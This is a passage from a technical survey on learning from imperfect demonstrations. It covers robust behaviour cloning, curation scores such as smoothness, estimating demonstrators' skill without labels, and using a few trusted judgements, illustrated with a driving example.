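Somebody still has to choose from the list. In semi-verified learning, as Charikar and colleagues call it, the learner also gets a few trusted data points, known to come from the good distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted points, since a good test can use each one to rule out a sizeable part of the list. In the example, if an instructor vouches for one driver recorded at 102 km/h, that is enough to pick the cluster at 100. Conversely, if k trusted points would solve a problem, an algorithm without any can draw many groups of k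 points from the untrusted data, solve the problem once for each group, and return all the answers. About (1/α)^k groups are enough to make it likely that at least one contains only good points.

The early lists were not very accurate. For data with a standard bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, the best answer on the list could miss the true mean by an amount that grew as the good fraction shrank. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can reach any accuracy ε, measured in standard deviations. The length it needs is

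L = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

and they also proved that no method can manage with a substantially shorter one. Halving the error roughly raises the length to the fourth power. The number of trusted points needed to choose from the list is only on the order of log L / ε², however many dimensions the data has. The untrusted dataset, on the other hand, has to be very large.

The good minority can be tiny if each person judges many items. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers reviewers who each give true-or-false answers on a random selection of items. Suppose every reviewer marks 10 driving clips as good or bad, and the good reviewers make no mistakes. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of marks for ten clips. If more than 1 in 1,024 reviewers is good, the correct set appears more often than that, so some other set must appear less often, and the learner can rule it out. Repeating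 this for every group of ten clips leaves few possible answers overall, and a fixed number of trusted marks is then enough to recover nearly all the true values. If 1 in 1,024 reviewers or fewer are good, the others can arrange their answers so that every set is equally common, and the data then contains no information.

However, the number of reviewers must grow as the tenth power of the number of clips, which means 10²⁰ reviewers for 100 clips. Meister and Valiant also give a much simpler case, in which the answers show only that all items share the same value, and one trusted answer determines whether they are all true or all false. The sign-reversed account of the driver has the same ambiguity.

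*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) gives a more practical result for crowds that label the same items. It cites a survey in which over 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so people can share a mistake. Its algorithm still works when, say, 80% of workers are hostile, using a fixed number of questions to a trusted source. If the other 20% never make mistakes, any answer given by more than 80% of workers must be right, because some good workers gave it. When fewer agree, each answer has the support of at least 20% of workers. Asking the trusted source then identifies everyone who answered wrongly, and removing them shrinks the crowd by at least a fifth without losing any good workers.

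The full result allows good workers some mistakes, but if 20% of workers are good, each good worker can be wrong on at most about 1% of items. It also requires asking many people the same question. A company could do this by showing the same clips to many reviewers, but ordinary recordings rarely show two drivers in exactly the same situation.

### Robust imitation from a good majority

Several imitation methods build the majority assumption into training, so that nobody has to remove demonstrations beforehand. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, alter the loss used in behaviour cloning. In its simplest form, their method splits the data at random into small batches, computes the average loss on each, and trains on the batch with the median loss. If a fraction ε of the data is corrupt and no batch holds more than 1/(3ε) data points,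 at most a third of the batches can contain anything corrupt. The median batch then reflects clean data. (The analysis nominally allows any ε below one half, but above one third the size rule leaves no room for even one data point.)

In a simulated hopping task, the method's policy performed almost as well with 20% of the data corrupted as ordinary behaviour cloning did with none. In the motorway example, with ε at 5%, the method would treat the five careful drivers as the corruption and learn to drive at 120 km/h, as its guarantee implies.

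Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) state in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* that more than half of the data must come from the expert. Their method, RIL-Co, trains a policy by trial and error, with rewards from a pair of classifiers that learn without labels to separate expert behaviour from other behaviour. Each classifier trains on half the demonstrations and on the other classifier's predictions about which ones are bad, which keeps either from becoming overconfident in its own errors.

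The method uses a loss function with a special symmetry: the loss for calling a data point good and the loss for calling it bad always add up to the same constant. Under their assumptions, the quantity the classifier minimises then becomes

R = (α − κ/2) · R_clean + constant

where R_clean is the error the classifier would have with perfect labels, and κ rises from 0 to 1 as the policy's behaviour approaches the expert's. If α is above one half, the bracket stays positive throughout training, so reducing R also reduces the true error. If only 10% of the data is good, the bracket turns negative once κ passes 0.2. From then on, a classifier that improves by its own measure gets worse at recognising the expert, and the policy learns from its verdicts.

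Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on simulated walking robots with up to about 43% bad data, and it did best of the methods they compared when about 20% or more of the data was bad. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later tested it with data that was only 50% or 10% good. The baseline was GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. On a four-legged robot called Ant, GAIL scored 5,660 and 5,542 in the two conditions when trained on the good data alone, and 1,387 and 1,440 when trained on all the data with no attempt to handle bad data. RIL-Co scored 102 and 2.

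RIL-Co did not collapse on every task. On a two-legged walker, it scored 1,187 and 1,140, which beat GAIL trained on all the data but was only about a third of GAIL's score with the good data alone. Pan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran RIL-Co with their own training setup. Still, RIL-Co fell well short of training on the good data in all eight comparisons, and in five of them it did worse than GAIL trained on all the data.

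Pan and colleagues avoid the majority assumption by using records of who supplied each demonstration. Their method can still swap good and bad, so they ask an expert to check five data points. They found that checking one worked about as well.

### Seven scores and two sorts of defect

Robotics engineers also score demonstrations on surface features such as length or smoothness. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven such scores in a simple simulation of an arm carrying an object to a goal. Bedi generated clean demonstrations with a script that nearly always succeeds, then introduced defects into 40% of the dataset. In one version the defects were subtle, such as shaky movement, tremor or a recording cut short. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way to the goal. Bedi calls this consistent wrong action a structural error.

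The table lists detection (AUROC) and policy success for each score. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Success is how often a policy completed the task after training on 150 of the demonstrations that the score kept. Bedi did not report success with subtle defects for two of the scores.

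| Score | What it rewards | AUROC, subtle | AUROC, early release | Success, subtle | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Action statistics that are hard to separate from the rest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| kNN | Closeness to the most similar demonstrations, including the arm's path | 0.87 | 0.86 | – | 48.0% |
| Length | Length of the trajectory | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
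| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | – | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | Smooth changes in speed | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | A mixture of action features | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
| Entropy | Varied actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| No filtering | | | | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | | | | 72.0% | 62.7% |

Isolation forest is a general-purpose outlier detector. It splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each point from the others, on the principle that outliers need fewer. It found the subtle defects almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the early releases. Bedi explains that it used only statistics of the arm's actions, while the early release showed up in the path. The kNN score included the path and did well on both.

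Early releases also did far more damage, lowering the policy's success rate by 27 percentage points compared with clean data. Filtering with the kNN score recovered 12 of those points, or about 45% of the loss, although Bedi gives the figure as a third in the text. Good detection did not guarantee a better policy. Trajectory alignment detected early releases reasonably well, but the policy trained on its filtered data hardly outperformed one trained on unfiltered data.

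Entropy had an AUROC of 0.00 because shaking makes actions more varied, so it ranked practically every subtle defect above every clean demonstration. Reversing the score would have made it a perfect detector, but knowing to reverse it would have required at least a few labels. In a follow-up study, Bedi did reverse the score, so that less variation counted as better. The defect in that study was early release, and the AUROC was again below chance, at 0.28.

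The detection figures are more dependable than the success rates. Bedi ran each condition only three times, and with subtle defects the success rates varied by up to 20 points between runs, so the 70.0% for smoothness could easily be due to chance. The audit covers only one task in a toy simulator, with one kind of policy and artificial defects. Bedi also chose the two sorts of defect so that one would show in the actions and the other only in the path, so some of the contrast results from that choice.

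### The LIBERO follow-up

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, also tested filtering on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks with realistic contact physics. The dataset contained 16 clean demonstrations and 64 early-release ones, and each filter kept the 60 with the highest scores. A policy trained on all 80 demonstrations succeeded in 3.3% of trials, compared with 93.3% for one trained on only the 16 clean ones. Filtering by trajectory alignment gave 90.0%. A new score based on when the gripper opened was the best detector of bad demonstrations, with an AUROC of 0.80, but the policy trained on the data it selected succeeded in only 13.3% of trials.

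Trajectory alignment got its 90% result on very bad data by comparing each demonstration with the average path of demonstrations already known to be clean. Bedi also fitted the kNN score and isolation forest to known clean data. Because all three scores relied on a trusted set, their results are weak evidence of how well filtering works on unlabelled data.

The result is also hard to explain. With only 16 clean demonstrations, any selection of 60 must contain at least 44 defective ones, or 73%. Filtering therefore reduced the defective share from 80% to 73% at best, yet success rose from 3.3% to 90.0%. Bedi suggests that trajectory alignment removed the most harmful demonstrations, but does not show why the 44 or more that remained did so little damage. It is just as odd that an ensemble averaging smoothness and gripper timing reached 91.1%, when the two scores alone gave 63.3% and 13.3%.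 Until someone reproduces these figures, they are weak evidence for any of the scores.

In Bedi's tests, successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while failures ran to the 500-step limit. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly on the full recordings. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, isolation forest fell from 1.00 to 0.44 and kNN from 1.00 to 0.71. Most of the apparent accuracy had come from differences in length, so the scores would be misleading on a task where failures end early, as when a driver crashes.

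### The case for smoothness

Smoothness did badly on Bedi's early releases, but it has better support than most surface signs. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) bases its filter on research into human movement, so its information about good behaviour comes from outside the dataset. Skilled reaching tends to minimise jerk, and larger corrective efforts add more noise, so people who constantly correct themselves move less smoothly.

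Their filter, RINSE, has two versions. Spectral arc length (SAL) comes from rehabilitation medicine. It breaks the arm's speed over time into frequencies and plots the logarithm of each frequency's strength:

SAL = −Σₖ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²)

where fₖ is a frequency and Lₖ its log-strength. The sum is the length of the plotted curve. Tremor and hesitation add high-frequency bumps, which lengthen the curve and lower the score. The other version, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), fits a simple smooth curve to the arm's path and measures how far the real path departs from it. It treats the stretches before and after each grip or release separately, so that a necessary change of motion at those moments does not count as clumsiness.

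Kulkarni and colleagues explain why dropping shaky demonstrations should help behaviour cloning. When a policy minimises squared error, its expected loss is its own error plus the variance of the demonstrators' actions in the same situation. No policy can remove that variance, but dropping shaky demonstrations can lower it. In the simplest version of the argument, good and bad demonstrators take the same action on average and differ only in noise. If their average actions differ, lower variance does not show that the data has improved. For example, removing the five careful drivers from the motorway data reduces the variance of speed from 19 to zero.

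They tested the filter on robomimic data, where every demonstration completes its task, and on a real robot arm. The table shows the success rates of the trained policies.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | TED | SAL | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, all operators | 50 of 300 | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Square, Better operators | 50 of 100 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Tool Hang, proficient operator | 100 of 200 | 58% | 71% | 63% |
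| Transport, all pairs | 50 of 300 | 46% | 55% | 39% |
| Transport, Better pairs | 25 of 50 | 36% | 54% | 42% |
| Push Block, real robot | 100 of 200 | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| Pick and Place, real robot | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

The gains are uneven, but the ranking clearly reflects a real difference between demonstrations. On Push Block, random selections of 100 demonstrations gave only 59% on average, so the improvement did not come from using less data. Among the Better operators' demonstrations on Square, the smoother half, as measured by TED, gave 82%, and the rougher half gave 47%.

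Choosing between the two versions, TED and SAL, is harder. TED produced worse policies than training on all the data for Tool Hang and for Transport with Better pairs, and SAL did so for Pick and Place. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest SAL for free movement and TED for precise contact, which fits some of these results, but an engineer with a new task would have to train policies with both to be sure. Results were also mixed when they used smoothness to choose which older recordings to reuse for ten LIBERO tasks. Average success rose from 40.6% to 46.2% with TED and 45.0% with SAL, but success on one stove task fell from 84% to 72% with TED and 68% with SAL.

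These results are compatible with Bedi's, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failed demonstrations, and they describe smoothness as necessary but not sufficient for quality. A check that the object reached its goal would have caught the early releases before anyone measured smoothness. Without that check, an arm that drops its load and continues smoothly to the goal can score very well on smoothness.

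For driving, the company could first discard every trip that ended in a collision and then rank the rest by smoothness. This would remove much of the jerky acceleration and braking, but it would keep aggressive drivers who drive smoothly and might drop a careful one who braked hard for a child. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that even TED can penalise sudden movements that a task requires.

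## Estimating demonstrators' skill without labels

Most datasets record who supplied each demonstration, so researchers can estimate each person's skill by comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, then give more weight to the more skilled people. Unlike scoring each demonstration separately on a surface feature such as smoothness, this doesn't require anyone to choose a sign of quality in advance. But the estimates depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes, and the methods differ mainly in those assumptions.

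### Estimating reviewers and answers together

Estimating people's skill without labels is much older than modern imitation learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers several people who answer the same questions when nobody has an answer key. Its method starts with a guess at the answers, then alternates between estimating each person's error rates from the likely answers and using those rates to weight the votes and re-estimate the answers.

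Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each mark 20 driving clips as good or bad. All three agree on 11. Ben disagrees with the other two on 4 clips, Cal on another 4, and Ann on one, which Ann calls bad and the others call good.

1. Take the majority verdict on each clip as a first guess at the answers.
2. Score the reviewers against those answers. Ann is right on 19 of 20 clips (95%), and Ben and Cal on 16 each (80%).
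3. Use these rates to reconsider the answers. If good and bad clips are equally common and the reviewers err independently, the odds that Ann's disputed clip is bad are (0.95/0.05) × (0.20/0.80) × (0.20/0.80) = 19/16. That is a probability of 54%, so Ann now outvotes the other two.
4. Score the reviewers again, counting each answer in proportion to its probability. Ben and Cal drop to 77%, and Ann rises slightly.

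In the next round, the disputed clip has a 65% probability of being bad. Further rounds move Ann's estimated accuracy towards 100% and the others' towards 75%, which is how often each agrees with her. The full method estimates each reviewer's error rates separately for good clips and bad clips, so it can represent a reviewer who often passes bad clips but never fails good ones.

Ann gets the highest skill estimate because Ben and Cal each agree with Ann on 75% of clips but with each other on only 60%. This is good evidence that Ann is the most skilled if the three make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Cal had learned the same wrong rule from the same instructor, they would agree with each other most, and Ann would get the lowest estimate.

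### One best policy plus random noise

Drivers are harder to compare than reviewers, because two drivers rarely meet exactly the same situation and several actions may be acceptable in it. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted the idea to this setting in a method called ILEED. It gives demonstrator i an expertise level between 0 and 1 in each situation s:

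ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

Here f(s) lists how much each of several skills matters in the situation, ωᵢ lists how strong the demonstrator is in each skill, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, if the two skills are judging gaps and parking, a junction might have f = (2, 0) and a tight parking space f = (0, 2). A driver with ω = (1, −1) then has a level of 0.88 at the junction and 0.12 in the parking space.

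The level says how closely the demonstrator follows the best policy π*. The rest of the time, the demonstrator picks one of the |A| available actions at random:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

Training jointly adjusts the policy, the skills each situation needs and each demonstrator's skills to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every level is 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. Otherwise, an action counts for less when it could easily be noise. Suppose there are four actions and the current policy gives the recorded one a probability of 0.5. If the demonstrator's level is 0.9, the action has 95% of the influence on the policy that it would have in behaviour cloning. If the level is 0.1, it has only 18%.

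For continuous actions such as steering angles, a lower skill level widens the spread of actions around the best policy without moving its centre. Under this assumption, an unskilled driver aims for the same speed as a skilled one but hits it less exactly. This describes the jerky driver well but the habitual speeder badly, because the speeder aims for a higher speed.

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED on small grid games with simulated demonstrators. In an obstacle-avoidance game with a maximum score of 1, they combined one good demonstrator with nine who acted almost at random. Behaviour cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED 0.91. Separating good demonstrators from bad ones cannot explain the whole difference, because when all ten followed the good policy 99% of the time, behaviour cloning still scored 0.63 and ILEED 0.94.

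ILEED's gains were smaller with the robomimic operators. Over seven combinations of operators on the Square task, it averaged 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for behaviour cloning with memory. It raised success from 66.0% to 72.7% with the two Better operators, and from 39.3% to 46.7% with the two Worse ones. With all six operators together, the group with the most variation in skill, both methods scored 78.0%.

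From chess endgames, ILEED also ranked five rating bands of players in the correct order of skill without seeing their ratings, though the top two bands were almost tied (0.9328 and 0.9329). These three experiments used a single skill level per demonstrator, because letting the level vary with the situation had not helped. Varying it did help in a fourth experiment, where three simulated demonstrators each knew one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.44, and ILEED's policy scored 0.70. The policy did adequately on two tasks, and most of its failures were on the third.

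These results are four years old, and ILEED did less well in a recent comparison. Pan and colleagues tested it on simulated walking and swimming robots, where the bad data came from a poorly trained controller instead of random noise. ILEED beat plain behaviour cloning in five of eight tests, mostly by small margins, and lost in the other three.

### Two explanations of a 70% choice

Even if bad behaviour really is random, the recordings may not determine how much of it there is. Suppose a driver can brake or keep going at an amber light, and brakes 70% of the time. With two actions, ILEED's formula gives

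0.7 = ρp + (1 − ρ)/2

where p is how often the best policy brakes. One solution is p = 100% with an expertise level of 0.4. Another is p = 90% with a level of 0.5. Any p from 70% to 100% works with a suitable level, so more recordings of the same driver at the same light don't help.

Adding a second driver, who brakes 60% of the time, makes it possible to rank the two drivers if the formula holds. The first driver's level must then be twice the second's, whatever the best policy is. But the company wants the best policy, which remains uncertain. The uncertainty matters because a car that brakes at 90% of such lights behaves noticeably differently from one that always brakes.

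Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can disappear when situations share skills. If a driver's skill level at the amber light is tied to the levels at junctions and roundabouts, lowering it at the light would worsen the fit elsewhere. But the proof assumes that the true skill requirements of every situation are known. In practice, ILEED has to learn them from the same recordings, which Beliaev and colleagues say can be hard, for example when the demonstrators have not explored every kind of situation.

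### Guessing who did it

Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, allows bad behaviour to follow any pattern, as long as all demonstrators share it. Let G be the mix of situations and actions that a good policy produces, and B the mix that a bad policy produces. Demonstrator i's data is then

Dᵢ = αᵢG + (1 − αᵢ)B

where αᵢ, the expertise level, is the share of that person's data that came from the good policy. Nobody knows αᵢ, G or B.

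The method first trains a classifier to predict who produced each action, which the dataset records. Suppose two drivers supplied equal amounts of data, with levels of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that an action came from the first driver is 0.9 if only the good policy produces it and 0.1 if only the bad policy does. If the classifier gives the first driver a probability of 0.7 for some action, the probability that the action is good is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Pan and colleagues call this probability the optimality score.

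The conversion requires the levels, so LEOS-IL estimates them with an alternating procedure like Dawid and Skene's. It starts with random levels and trains the scoring model. It then updates each demonstrator's level to the share of their actions that score above one half, and repeats the training and updating. If all the levels end up nearly the same, it restarts with new random ones, because it can only learn from differences between demonstrators.

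To make the levels recoverable, Pan and colleagues also assume that some recorded actions could only be good and some could only be bad. Without such actions, the data could be fitted equally well by treating the first driver's whole output as the good policy and the second driver's as the bad one, with levels of 1 and 0.

In a second stage, a policy learns by trial and error, using the scores as rewards. LEOS-IL keeps updating the scoring model as the policy reaches situations the demonstrations did not cover.

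Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six demonstrators in two conditions. Skill levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in the general test, so half the data was good, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the low test, so only a tenth was good. The table gives the average reward of the trained policies. The last column is for GAIL trained on only the good data.

| Robot and test | ILEED | Best baseline using all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
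|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, general | 1,428 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, general | 1,526 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, general | 17 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, general | 440 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, low | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, low | 3,768 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, low | 34 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d, low | 605 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

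LEOS-IL beat every baseline that used all the data by a factor of at least 1.8, and in half of the comparisons it also beat GAIL trained on the good data alone. Its estimated skill levels were almost exact in the general test, but in the low test they were too high, though in the right order. On Ant, for example, true levels of 0.05 to 0.15 came out as 0.15 to 0.25. At first only 52% of the actions it labelled good on Ant were good, but the second stage raised this to 98%.

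However, the test data favoured the method because it fit the equation exactly. Rather than recording people, Pan and colleagues built each demonstrator by mixing 5,000 actions from the early and finished versions of one robot controller. Real people have more varied faults and don't switch between novice and master from one moment to the next.

The method also relied on outside information, because its second stage treats a fixed share of the data as good, and Pan and colleagues set this to the true share. On Ant in the low test, where the true share was 10%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 3,663 when they set it to 15%, and to 1,757 at 20%. Setting it to 5% did almost no harm, so a company that didn't know the true share would do better to guess low.

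### Swapping good and bad

Nothing in the equation for Dᵢ says which of the two policies is the good one. If we exchange G and B and replace every level α by 1 − α, the data is exactly the same:

(1 − αᵢ)B + αᵢG = Dᵢ

Flipping the skill scores moves a demonstrator from 0.9 to 0.1 and reverses the ranking, so a policy trained on the new scores would learn the bad behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-reversed account of a driver has the same symmetry.

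Pan and colleagues break the symmetry by asking an expert whether a few of the predicted labels are right. If most are wrong, they flip every score and every level. They used five checks in the main experiments and varied the number on Ant. With one check, the reward was 5,434 in the general test and 5,810 in the low test; with five, it was 6,085 and 5,932. One check is nearly enough because the only question is whether to flip. Semi-verified learning can similarly use a few trusted points to pick one answer from a short list.

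The check is only as reliable as the labels it tests. In the general test, more than 99% of the labels were right, apart from a possible swap. In the main runs of the low test on Ant, 90% were right. At that accuracy, one randomly chosen check would give the wrong answer one time in ten, and the majority of five checks would be wrong less than one time in a hundred.

A more serious problem would arise with real drivers, since the classifier can use any difference between them to predict who drove each clip. Suppose half of the company's drivers work nights. Speeds and traffic differ at night, so shift could separate the drivers better than skill. The expert might then approve a well-driven daytime clip, and the method would label daytime driving good and night driving bad. The expert's check selects one of the two groups without testing whether they reflect skill. To test that, the company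 would need to check enough clips to notice bad ones in the approved group.

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, found a similar pattern in a different problem, where recordings show what happened but not which actions caused it. If a television in a video keeps changing channel, it may be faulty or someone may be using a remote control. If the channel changes more often with some viewers than with others, the viewers are probably causing it. Schur proved that the hidden actions and their effects can be identified from the recordings if the demonstrators are sufficiently varied, but not which action is which. When the effects vary smoothly from one situation to the next, a few labelled examples can then show which action is which in every situation.

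### When the form of the noise is unknown

ILEED assumes that bad behaviour is random, and LEOS-IL assumes that everyone's bad behaviour comes from the same policy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied the problem without such an assumption. In their setting, a single expert follows a clean policy most of the time and an unknown noise policy otherwise. The aim is to match the clean policy.

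Without further assumptions, estimating demonstrators' skill from unlabelled data can be impossible, however much data there is. Suppose a recorded driver stops at 80% of amber lights and drives through 20%. The driver may intend to stop every time and slip 20% of the time. Or the driver may intend to stop at 89% of lights and slip 10% of the time, always by driving through, since 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. Or the driver may make no slips and deliberately run one amber light in five. All three accounts fit the data, but each implies a different policy to imitate.

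Sriraman and colleagues then give conditions under which the clean policy can be recovered. The expert must always take the same action in the same situation. The noise must make up at most a share α of the behaviour, and no single action may account for more than a share ρ of the noise, with

α(1 + ρ) < 1

The learner must also be able to ask the noisy expert what to do in situations that the learner itself has reached.

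The expert's intended action appears at least 1 − α of the time, and noise can produce any other action at most αρ of the time. The inequality makes the first number larger than the second, so the intended action is the most common one in every situation. Noise can make up well over half of the behaviour if it is spread thinly over many actions, but it must stay below one half if it is a habit that always produces the same wrong action, because ρ is then 1. The theorem therefore relies on a version of the majority assumption instead of knowledge of the noise, and applies it to one person's actions rather than to a group of people.

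Having to ask questions is a restriction, because learning from recordings alone can take a very large number of them. One slip may take the driver somewhere the clean policy would never go, and the rest of the recording then reveals little about that policy. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H), where η is the share of noise and H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. With 10% noise and 100 steps, that is a factor of nearly 40,000.

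They illustrated the difference by training small language models to add 31 numbers step by step. The expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step and produced only noise after its first error. Models that copied its recordings learned nothing, but those trained by the new method on the expert's answers about the models' own steps reached perfect accuracy.

The result concerns one expert. Several demonstrators with different faults would provide more information, but using it requires an assumption about how their faults differ.

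### Unreliable labels for language models

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies ILEED's formula to fine-tuning, in which a language model trains further on examples prepared by people. The demonstrators are annotators who choose one of K labels for a piece of text. Each annotator has a single skill level β, and the probability that they choose a given label is β times the language model's probability for it, plus (1 − β)/K for random guessing. Training adjusts the language model and the skill levels together.

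Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, REALM does not need several people to label the same item, because the language model can generalise from one text to similar ones. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had marked as personal attacks or not. They kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, ordinary fine-tuning was 84.7% accurate and REALM 92.4%. With all the labels, Dawid and Skene's method followed by fine-tuning was 91.6% accurate and REALM 93.5%. Training on the reference labels gave 96.3%.

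Choosing the best and worst workers made the differences between people unusually large. REALM had practically no effect on a dataset of emotions in online comments, which trained raters of similar quality had labelled. A company could therefore apply the method without knowing whether its annotators differ in quality, and would probably lose little if they don't.

REALM also treats disagreement as a sign of error. Ghiasvand and colleagues contrast REALM with work on subjective questions, such as what counts as toxic, where researchers keep the disagreement because people may legitimately give different answers. In driving, some people may merge early and others late, and both may be fine. If late mergers are in the minority, a method that assumes one best policy is likely to rate their merging as bad.

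### A bias that most demonstrators share

All these methods infer skill from agreement, but a shared mistake also produces agreement. Suppose ten drivers supply equal amounts of data from a road with a limit of 50 km/h. Nine drive at 60 95% of the time and at 50 otherwise, and one does the reverse. ILEED's formula fits this data best if the best policy is to always drive at 60. It then estimates the nine speeders' expertise level at 0.9. The careful driver chooses 60 less often than random guessing would, so that driver gets the minimum level, 0. More recordings of the same behaviour would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

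LEOS-IL could do better here because it could separate driving at 60 from driving at 50, and an expert who saw a few clips could say that 50 is correct. But this works only because the drivers differ. If all ten sped equally often, the speeding would be part of both G and B, and comparing drivers would not reveal it. An expert might still notice it in a clip, but the method only lets the expert keep the labels or swap them.

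In one simulation, Ghiasvand and colleagues split the questions in PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, equally among three simulated annotators. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Each question has only one wrong answer, so the two bad annotators err in the same direction, like people with a common bias. REALM's training objective favours the wrong answers. Its average loss would be about 0.45 for a model that learned them and 0.57 for one that learned the right ones.

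Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model reached only 26% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while REALM reached 76%. The labels cannot explain REALM's success, because most of them were wrong. The language model had probably learned something about everyday physics before it was trained on the annotators' labels, so its predictions tended to agree with the reliable annotator from the start.

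That advantage can be lost. With a smaller model, REALM's accuracy was 65% with two bad annotators, 54% with four and 44% with nine. With two bad annotators, accuracy was 66% when the estimated levels could change quickly during training, but 41% when they changed slowly, because the language model learned the wrong answers before the levels could adjust. An engineer without any correct answers to check against would not know which setting to choose.

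## Adding a little outside judgement

A few judgements from someone who recognises good behaviour can supply what skill estimates lack. An instructor might score some of the driving company's clips, rank a dozen trips from worst to best, or vouch for a handful of drivers. A learning method then has to extend those judgements to thousands of hours of unchecked recordings.

### Scoring a fraction of the data

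Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask for confidence scores. The score r(x) is the probability that x, an action together with its situation, came from the best policy and not from a worse one. They argue that scoring is easier than performing, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without having the ball control it takes. If a share α of the data is good, Bayes' rule gives

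p_good(x) = (r(x) / α) · p(x)

where p(x) is how often x occurs in the whole dataset and p_good(x) is how often it occurs in the good part. Weighting each clip by r/α therefore turns the mixed data into good data. The average score serves as an estimate of α.

The table shows this applied to clips of lane changes, first with reliable scores and then with scores from an instructor who admires smooth driving and overlooks its effect on others.

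| Lane change | Share of clips | Sound score | Weighted share | Second instructor's score | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 30% | 0.9 | 69% | 0.9 | 51% |
| Hesitant | 50% | 0.2 | 26% | 0.2 | 19% |
| Cutting in | 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.8 | 30% |

The second instructor's scores make cutting in more common than it was before weighting. But uniformly harsh scoring does no damage, because halving every score also halves α and leaves the weights the same.

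Scoring every clip would be expensive, but the 2IWIL method needs scores for only some of them. It trains a classifier in which a clip with score r counts as a good example with weight r and as a bad one with weight 1 − r. The classifier then predicts scores for the remaining clips, and GAIL trains a policy on the whole weighted dataset.

Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. One fully trained controller and two half-trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, so about a third was good, and 20% of the data had scores. 2IWIL did much better than both GAIL without weights and GAIL with only the scored data. On a two-legged walker, GAIL with only the scored data got a fifth of the way from random to optimal performance.

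Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the second step. A variant called IC-GAIL avoids predicting scores. It uses the existing scores to help estimate the bad behaviour, then trains the policy so that a mixture of the policy's behaviour and the bad behaviour matches the whole dataset. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but ended with better policies.

In these experiments, a classifier trained beforehand gave the scores instead of a human judge. Both methods still worked well when Wu and colleagues added random noise to those scores on one task. But noise that varies independently from clip to clip largely averages out when a classifier learns from many clips, whereas a judge's consistent preference for something like smooth cut-ins does not.

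### Learning a reward from rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two trips was better than to give either a number. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such comparisons in a method called T-REX. It trains a network to assign a reward to each situation so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If R_A and R_B are the totals for trips A and B, the modelled probability that B is better is

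P(B better than A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

and training minimises the average of −log P over pairs in which B really did rank higher. With totals of 2 for A and 3 for B, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the totals the other way round, the loss is 1.31, which pushes the network to correct them. A policy then learns by trial and error to maximise the learned reward.

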